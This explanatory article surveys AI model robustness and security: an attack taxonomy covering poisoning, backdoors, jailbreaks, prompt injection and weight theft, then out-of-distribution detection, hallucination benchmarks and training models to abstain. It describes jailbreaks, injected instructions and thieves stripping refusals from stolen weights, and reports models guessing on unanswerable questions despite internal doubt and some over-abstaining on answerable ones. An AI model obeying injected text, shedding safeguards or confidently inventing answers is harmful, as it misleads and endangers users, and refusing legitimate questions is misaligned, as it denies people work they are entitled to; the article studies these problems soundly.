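# Robustness and security of AI models: abnormal inputs, deliberate attacks and the confidential knowledge models hold

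## What a trained model is, what it holds and why attackers want it

The robustness of an AI model is how well it keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when somebody is trying to make it fail. Its security also depends on whether outsiders can get information that a developer, a customer or a member of the public meant to keep private. Research on deliberate attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put the number of papers published between 2021 and July 2024 at more than 11,000.

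### How a model is made and used

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph or a sentence goes in as numbers, the function combines these with the weights, and an answer comes out. The model's abilities depend on the values of its weights, which are learned in training rather than set by hand.

Training needs a stock of examples and a training loss, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. With N examples, inputs xᵢ, desired outputs yᵢ and weights θ, the loss is

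L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f is the model and ℓ scores a single example. The training program works out which way each weight would have to move for L to fall, moves all of them a small step in that direction, and does this again and again, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with η the size of the step.

A language model, the kind behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that three words make about four tokens. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss at each point in the training text is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.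 Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, so the model comes to give real text a higher probability.

The training examples come from particular websites, cameras and years. Statisticians treat that source as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. A low loss is evidence that the model will perform well on further examples from this distribution, but not on inputs from elsewhere.

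Vassilev and colleagues describe the stages in which developers train large language models. Pretraining on huge quantities of internet text gives the model its general abilities, including some the developer does not want it to have. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests largely in these later stages. The abilities from pretraining remain, however, and many attacks work by regaining access to them.

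People use most leading models through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and receive text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and change it. The text that goes into a language model is called its prompt. A company building a product on the model normally puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, and may also use software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. A surrounding program carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, such as opening a web page or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model as new input.

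### Accident and attack

A model can fail without being attacked. For example, a road-sign classifier trained only on photographs from dry summers may misclassify a sign half covered in snow. The snowy sign is an out-of-distribution input, one from a different source or situation than the training data. In an attack, an adversary chooses an input or adds a training example to cause an error. NIST's guide covers only attacks, not accidental failures.

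Both kinds of failure often occur because training constrains the model's behaviour near its examples but only loosely elsewhere. The risk has to be measured differently for each, though. Suppose a classifier errs on one image in 100,000. For people submitting everyday photographs, the risk is the average of the loss ℓ over the inputs that arise in ordinary use, and this error rate may be quite tolerable. For an attacker, the relevant measure is the maximum of ℓ over all the inputs they can submit, because they can send a single bad image every time. Testing on random examples estimates the average but gives very little information about the maximum, so testers have to search deliberately for inputs with high loss.

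### Goals, access and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They begin with three goals familiar from computer security.

An attack on availability stops other people from using the system promptly and reliably. An attacker can poison the training data, corrupting it so that the model misbehaves, or send inputs that take unusual amounts of computing time or energy to process.

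An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have altered stop signs so that models classified them as speed-limit signs. Another integrity attack is the backdoor, misbehaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Much prompt injection is also an attack on integrity, because it makes the model treat text in a document or web page as an instruction from the user.

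A privacy attack extracts restricted information. NIST uses "privacy" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to include both personal details in the training data and the model's weights and design, which a security engineer would class as confidential instead.

Attackers may have a fourth goal with generative models, which produce text or images: misuse. The attacker is often the user, who wants the model to do something its owner has tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The harm comes from what the user does with the answer, and it can occur even if the system works normally for everyone else and reveals no secrets.

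How an attacker can pursue these goals depends on access. NIST gives separate lists for predictive models, which classify or estimate, and for generative ones. Put together they look like this:

| What the attacker controls | What that allows |
|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning, including the planting of backdoors |
| Labels on the training data | Poisoning with false labels; "clean-label" poisoning manages without this control |
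| Source code | Tampering with the training program or a library it relies on |
| The model itself | Changing the weights, for instance to plant a backdoor or remove refusals |
| Inputs at the time of use | Adversarial examples; setting off a backdoor already in place |
| Queries | Jailbreaks; extraction of training data, system prompts or facts about the model |
| Outside resources | Prompt injection through a page or document that the model will take in |

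Generative AI tends to spread this access across several organisations. One may collect the data, another train the model, a third host it and a fourth build the product, and an attacker can get in through any of them.

Finally, attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In NIST's definition, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. Researchers commonly use the term more loosely, for any attack made with access to the weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) but not the weights. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic for a model behind an API, but they are useful for finding the worst case. They also cover adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence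 in place. Black-box attacks are practical because they need only the access that every customer has.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately limit their classification to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave conventional break-ins to conventional security guides. The classification therefore mostly excludes an intruder copying the weights off a server, although this is about the most damaging breach of confidentiality a developer could suffer.

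### Four stores of confidential knowledge

Some of what attackers want is text that a model has memorised in its weights. Training is meant to extract general patterns, but a model also retains some specific examples, which can include email addresses, phone numbers and passages from copyrighted newspaper articles. A large model's training data come from an enormous number of sources, so an attacker who could never have broken into all of them can instead query one model trained on material from each.

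Other material reaches the model only while it runs. This includes the system prompt, which some companies regard as a trade secret, the documents and database rows that retrieval software adds, and whatever the user has typed or uploaded. None of it has to change the weights. An assistant is more useful when it has access to more information, so its owner has good reason to connect it to email, files and customer records. That access attracts attackers, because someone who can steer the assistant may not need to break into those systems separately.

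A model's abilities, such as writing good software or reasoning well about chemistry, are valuable apart from any documents it could recite. These abilities are stored in the model's weights, which *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, describes as holding months of engineering, curated data and computing budgets "in a compact, executable form". An attacker can try to steal the weight file directly. A slower method, called distillation, is to collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them.

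The last store, algorithmic insights, is mostly outside the model. These are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes architectures, data-cleaning methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it efficiently. The insights exist in code, internal documents and employees' memories. Written down, they range from tens of thousands of lines to a few sentences, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that even some of the most transformative could leak through an overheard phone call.

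### Why the weights are such a prize

A model's weights contain the result of nearly everything its developer spent on it, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now out of date, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives costs of hundreds of millions of dollars for closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Reproducing the weights legitimately would take computing power, data and algorithms, while someone who has stolen them needs only the architecture, which may be inferable from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion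 tokens of output.

The file is also difficult to keep in one place. A developer may train a model in a single facility but must run copies on many machines to serve customers, some of them rented or in shared data centres, as *CloakLM* points out. The copies stay the same for millions of requests, so a thief has plenty of time to steal one.

Stealing a model also frees the thief from the developer's supervision. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and filter answers, but it loses these controls when someone runs stolen weights elsewhere. Refusals trained into the weights remain, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale. Experience with models whose weights are public supports this warning. Justin Cappos, a professor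 of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". Someone who could easily pay for access may therefore still have reason to steal the weights, in order to use the model in ways the paid service forbids.

Having the weights also makes other attacks easier. An attacker who has them moves from black-box to white-box access, and can study the copy at leisure, develop attacks on it and try them on the original. This matters more because a small number of large models underlie a wide range of applications. Vassilev and colleagues note that a weakness in one of these models can affect everything built on it. An attack that exploits such a weakness may work against both a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taker, although each product's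 own filters and permissions will determine how much damage follows.

Concern about weight theft rests more on attackers' incentives than on recorded thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, and listed possible attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A well-executed theft might never become public.

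### A stolen model compared with a stolen idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a difference between weights and insights that affects who would steal each. A thief can immediately run, adapt and profit from stolen weights without doing any research, but gets only one model, as it was when stolen. An insight produces nothing right away, but the thief can use it to build the next model and later ones.

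Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival who had obtained the core techniques before publication would still have had to train its own large language models, but it could have made every one of them much more usable, and the advantage would have compounded.

Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Over roughly the same period, the computing power that went into leading models grew about fivefold a year. Better algorithms therefore account for a considerable part of the progress in language models, and a country short of chips has an obvious motive to steal those algorithms.

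But a recipe for training a leading model is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief who lacks these might still sell it to someone who has them. RAND's discussion of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows that good ideas can greatly reduce the computing a developer needs, but that using them still takes a lot of hardware. DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after using roughly a tenth of the computing power, and RAND credits algorithmic innovations with at least part of that saving. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run. That figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

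A criminal group would therefore generally gain more from weights, while a rival laboratory or a well-resourced state might prefer insights. For this reason, RAND treats the two as separate things to protect, each with its own scale of five security levels.

### What limits the attraction

Models go out of date quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI for about twelve months, which is still the record. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only slightly more than three months. A thief who needs months to plan the operation and more months to set up the hardware may end up with an outdated model.

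Free alternatives are also close behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone willing to wait that long can usually download a comparable model legally. The lag is longer in some of the areas that worry governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

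Falling costs also reduce how much a thief saves by stealing a model. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to drop once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. If the halving every eight months continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $12.5 million in two years, not counting any change in chip prices. Insights also lose value when a better technique replaces them or a competitor discovers them independently, which may take weeks or years.

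Running a large model is a further obstacle. The output cost of half a cent per thousand tokens assumes suitable equipment. Leading models had reached terabytes in size by 2024, too large for the memory of a single chip, so a thief needs a cluster of expensive processors and people who can operate it. A state can manage this easily, and a criminal group could perhaps rent what it needs, but an individual probably could not manage it.

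These limits matter most to a thief who wants to compete in the market, where being four months behind is costly. They matter much less to someone who wants a model for a single harmful purpose, because a model good enough for that purpose remains so after a better one appears. They also make little difference to the private information a model may hold, since a patient's diagnosis is as sensitive in an obsolete model as in the latest one.

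## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Developers usually evaluate a model on held-out test data, which comes from the same source as the training set but is not used in training. A low error rate on this data, like a low training loss, does not guarantee that the model will perform well on data from other sources.

If night-time photographs make up 0.1% of a collection of road-sign photographs, a classifier that gets all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to its test error. If a haulage firm then installs the classifier in lorries that take 60% of their photographs at night, its error rate will be at least 60%. If the collection had contained no night-time photographs, two models could have earned identical test scores and behaved quite differently in the lorries. More test data from the same source would not have revealed this difference. The developer needs either examples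 from the new situation or a way to detect, for each input, whether the situation has changed.

### Changed inputs and new classes

Researchers call such a mismatch between training data and later data a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A blurry photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes this from concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and right answers changes. For instance, an election can change the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?"

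A classifier can also be given something for which none of its answers is right, such as a picture of a car when its classes are all animals. Ideally, a detector would flag the car but let the classifier label a blurry photo of a dog "dog". A detector that reacts to blur will reject images that the classifier could have handled. Much detection research reserves "out-of-distribution" for new classes like the car, although the blurry dog is also outside the training distribution in the ordinary sense. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of tests for detectors, included both kinds of image and counted altered images of familiar classes as normal. All current methods performed much worse on this combined test.

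### Scores for unfamiliarity

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of the network produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it, the energy:

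E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Take a classifier with three classes and logits (2, 0, 0). The sum of exponentials is about 7.39 + 1 + 1 = 9.39, so the softmax confidence is 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and the energy is −log 9.39, or about −2.2. Adding 8 to every logit gives (10, 8, 8) and multiplies every exponential by e⁸. This factor cancels in the softmax, so the confidence stays at 0.79, but the energy falls by 8 to about −10.2. The first input therefore appears less familiar when judged by energy, even though both have the same softmax confidence.

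Liu and colleagues found a similar pair among real images. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and birds. It gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the logit of the correct class and this logit dominates the sum. This is only a tendency, because the training loss, like softmax, stays the same if all the logits rise together, so it does not fix the level that energy measures.

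Other detectors work with features, the numbers that the network computes for an input just before the last layer. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes early methods that modelled the training features as a set of Gaussian, or bell-shaped, clusters and measured a new input's distance from them. The squared Mahalanobis distance of features h from a cluster with centre μ and covariance matrix Σ is (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). This measure gives more weight to differences in directions where the training examples vary little. A later method assumes no particular cluster shape and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

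### How well the detectors work

Researchers mostly report two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a random normal input scores as more normal than a random abnormal one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

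The other figure, FPR95, is the rate of false positives at 95% recall. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and report the share of abnormal inputs that it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues instead set it to catch 95% of abnormal inputs, and report the share of normal inputs that the detector flags by mistake. Lower is better in both cases, but a reader comparing papers has to check which convention each one follows.

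Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 on six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33% by using energy instead of softmax confidence, although softmax confidence still had the better AUROC on two of the six. Fine-tuning the classifier to give high energy to a large stock of unrelated web images lowered the average FPR95 further, to 3.3%. Even though these web images were varied, the rate still differed between test sets, with 1.0% on house numbers and 5.3% on textures.

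*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives results for a recent detector built on a model trained on images and text. "Near" images resemble the normal ones, and "far" images look quite different.

| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 categories) | NINCO, hand-picked photographs of other things (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
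| ImageNet-1K | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |

The detector separates photographs from handwritten digits almost perfectly, but it is bad at separating photographs of one kind of object from photographs of another. For ImageNet, part of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues labelled the collections that detectors found hard as "near". But they sorted the CIFAR collections by content, and the gap there is at least as wide.

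In a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, none performs best on every dataset. Recent gains have been small. The method in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) beat the next best on ImageNet-1K by 0.88 percentage points of AUROC. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that the loss curves more sharply around the trained weights for unfamiliar inputs. Measuring that curvature takes a lot of computation, so their detector measures curvature with respect to the features instead. It gained 1.63 points on average.

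Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 82% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag 82 abnormal ones and 4,995 normal ones, so more than 98% of its alarms will be false.

### Networks that grow more confident far from their data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built on ReLU networks, a very common type, become more confident as inputs become less like the training data.

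A ReLU network repeatedly replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logit for each class k follows a linear formula, f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k. For almost any input x, as a multiplier α grows, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The gap between the highest logit and each of the others then grows linearly with α, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same v_k in that region.

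Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit. Energy can fail in the same way. If the highest logit rises with α, the energy keeps falling, and an input very far from the training data scores as very familiar.

Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. The experiments are still discouraging. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled them up until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they brought the scaled images back into the valid range, four ordinary classifiers each gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. The digit classifier had an error rate of 0.51% on its own test set, yet averaged 82% confidence on handwritten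 letters. (Some letters do look like digits, which excuses a little of this.)

They also trained classifiers to spread their confidence evenly over the classes on noise images, including the worst cases they could find near each noise image. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on house numbers then fell from 80% to 26%. The digit classifier's average confidence on letters fell only from 82% to 75%, so inputs closer to the training data were again harder to handle.

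### What can be proved about detection

A better score will not solve the problem in general. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that sees only normal examples and must then handle abnormal ones in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration.

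No algorithm can do this if all pairs of distributions are allowed, because some inputs could then belong to either one, such as a pen stroke that might be the digit 1 or a letter l. The best decision depends on how often the stroke occurs among abnormal inputs, and the training examples contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for distributions that do not overlap. It applies to detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. Their 2024 paper extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so switching to that measure does not avoid them.

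Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions. For fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet it, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about unlimited training data is of little practical use.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more useful condition, which is that normal and abnormal inputs always lie more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an abnormal input, and as examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover the normal ones. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one can say in advance how many examples will be enough. Sufficiently smooth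 distributions that do not overlap are learnable too. Without some such condition, every algorithm fails on some non-overlapping distributions, even if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

The distance condition fits the benchmark results fairly well. Digits and photographs are far apart, but two collections of everyday objects may be too close together for a detector to distinguish.

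### Language models and semantic entropy

Nobody can usefully describe the training distribution of a large language model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that the training text covers a vast range of situations and may include the questions researchers want to use as tests. Novelty is also a poor guide to difficulty. A model may have no trouble writing a sonnet about value added tax, even if the training text contains nothing like it, but may get a plainly worded question wrong because it never learned the relevant fact. Research has therefore moved towards estimating whether the model's answer is reliable.

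The probability of the answer's tokens is an obvious measure, but it mixes up doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented in *Nature* in 2024, removes the competition. A program puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. In its simplest form the score is

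SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean Paris, however they are phrased, the semantic entropy is 0. With seven for Paris and three for Lyon it is 0.61, and with ten different cities 2.30.

The method requires the model to answer every question several times. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong answers also score 0.

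### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Semantic entropy and token probability measure a model's uncertainty about its answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) found that judging whether an answer is right and judging whether the question can be answered at all require different signals. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, which requires several answers per question, because the experiments used only one.

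The study covered five open-weight models with between 2 and 14 billion weights. Each received up to 300 questions from a benchmark called SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. Wagner recorded two kinds of signal: the model's confidence in the tokens it produced, and its hidden state, the numbers inside the network once it had processed the question. Simple classifiers then tried to predict from each signal whether an answer was correct and whether the question had an answer. These are the ranges of AUROC across the five models, with 0.5 being chance:

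| Signal | Is the answer right? | Can the question be answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ in style from the others. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on 1,000 questions from CREPE, a collection of real questions from an internet forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. The words alone now gave only 0.59. The trained classifiers scored 0.69–0.73 with the hidden state and 0.50–0.58 with output confidence. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best. The hidden state was still a better signal than output confidence, but only a moderately good one.

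Detection from the hidden state was accurate enough to be useful in practice. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions flagged as suspect from the hidden state, the figures fell to 42% and 14%.

Wagner also set separate thresholds for the two signals, with limits on how many unanswerable questions and wrong answers could get through. On the same model, the separate thresholds let through 12 of 16 correct answers, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone. A trained combination of both signals let through 13, so a single score can work if it draws on both. Sixteen answers is a very small sample, and the models are small too. Reading the hidden state also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a paid API do not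 normally have.

### Concepts that do not exist

In *PhantomBench* (June 2026), Jung and Gonen tested models on more than 62,000 made-up concepts. They recombined pieces of real names to get terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Battle for Wagner", then discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. This makes responses easy to mark, because any information a model supplies about such a concept is made up. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that supply such information instead of abstaining (declining to answer or saying that the model does not know).

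Six widely used open-weight models took the full test. On average, they hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The overall rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The gap between the two kinds of question was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of 15 further models that took parts of the test. For invented terms, it hallucinated 3% of the time when asked about existence and 35% when asked about meaning. Even models that can reject a concept when asked directly whether it exists seem to answer questions that assume it does.

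Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama 3 hallucinated 26% of the time with 8 billion weights and 51% with 70 billion. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are not estimates for current leading systems.

A low rate can also reflect a general reluctance to answer. The models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-8B abstained on all the unanswerable questions and on 36% of the answerable ones. Its questions had the same weakness as SelfAware's to a greater degree, since a simple classifier could pick out the unanswerable ones from the wording alone, with an AUROC of 0.98.

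Few users will ask about an invented concept such as entermolecule chemistry, but many ask about rare diseases or obscure points of law. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real concepts, but at only 0.32 with those for common ones. They noticed that web search often helps a chatbot abstain, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. It may help less with a rare real term, because the search finds a few pages that the model still has little knowledge to interpret.

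## What a system should do when it may be wrong

Detection scores and semantic entropy help to estimate how likely a model is to be right, but somebody still has to decide what the system does with the estimate. It can carry on with the task or use a fallback, a safe action that replaces the task, such as stopping, undoing a change or handing over to a person. For a model that answers questions, the usual fallback is abstention. (Refusing a harmful request is a separate matter, since the model may be perfectly able to answer it.)

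### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a success is worth 1, an error 0 and a fallback c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, while the fallback is always worth c. The system should therefore act only if p > c.

Suppose a system has a probability p = 0.6 of succeeding if it acts, and falling back earns c = 0.8 points, where a success earns 1 point and an error earns 0. Over 100 such tasks, always acting would bring 60 successes and 40 errors, for a total of 60 points, while always falling back would earn 80. The system should fall back, even though it would probably succeed if it acted.

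The value of c reflects how bad an error is. Subtracting c from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − c leaves the best choice unchanged, and gives 1 for a success, 0 for a fallback and −c/(1 − c) for an error. At c = 0.8 the reward for an error is −4, so it takes four successes to make up for one error, and at c = 0.9 it takes nine.

If a success is worth S, a fallback F and an error E, the same reasoning gives a threshold of (F − E)/(S − E). The threshold falls if the fallback becomes less useful or errors become less harmful, so it depends on the situation as much as on the system.

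### Why models guess

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, which amounts to setting c to 0. Guessing is then better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for every test that marks answers right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up selecting for guessing.

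OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

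Training in step-by-step reasoning, which usually rewards correct final answers, seems to make the problem worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises and others lacked a necessary fact. For example, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.

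Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which they had been trained on, and often made up the missing information. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096 improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve abstention, and reduced it on one dataset. Model size made almost no difference to abstention.

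The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the results. The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and answer it anyway. If so, they mainly lack a reason to act on the doubt, and training could supply one.

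### Training a model to fall back

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that the obvious approach, training with the rewards 1, c and 0, can produce a model that always falls back.

This happens because reinforcement learning runs the model several times on each task and makes the runs with above-average rewards more likely. Early in training, the model fails most of the time, so a fallback worth 0.4 earns more on average than an attempt that succeeds once in ten tries, and the model learns to fall back. Once every run on a task is a fallback, they all earn 0.4, so no run is above average and the model can't learn anything more from that task.

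In symbols, with p_S, p_F and p_E for the probabilities of success, fallback and error, this method maximises the average reward

J = p_S + c·p_F

Arora and colleagues proved that the gradient of J shrinks in proportion to 1 − p_F as p_F approaches 1. They saw the collapse in a small network that had to either solve a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With one standard training method, the network always retreated at every value of c they tried from 0.3 upwards, and it stopped retreating altogether at 0.1.

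Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, so training still pushes strongly toward success when successes are rare. In a simple softmax model of the three outcomes with p_F = 0.99, p_S = p_E = 0.005 and c = 0.4, the gradient on the logit for success is about 0.003 under the average reward and about 0.6 under the new objective, some 200 times larger.

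The new objective does not quite reproduce the rule of trying only when p > c. Suppose the model succeeds with probability q whenever it tries a task, and further training cannot improve q. The model then maximizes the objective by always trying when q is at least c, and by trying a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time when q is lower. For q = 0.6 and c = 0.8, it would try half the time, whereas under the rule it would never try. The extra attempts reduce the reward somewhat, but they produce the successes that training needs.

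In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, for five values of c at once. They added a sentence to each problem specifying how cautious the model should be. They tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Raising c from 0 (the boldest setting) to 0.8 (the most cautious) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

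This is a large improvement, but the model still answered too often for this setting. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems before training and at most 17.8% after, so at most two thirds of the answers it still gave were right. With c = 0.8, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. Abstaining on every problem would have scored 80 points per 100 problems, and the trained model scored at most 76.

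In the game Minesweeper, the more cautious model also won more often. A model trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while one trained without a fallback won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to win. No language model in the study had more than 4 billion weights, and none worked on long tasks or as a coding agent, where a wrong action could do much more damage.

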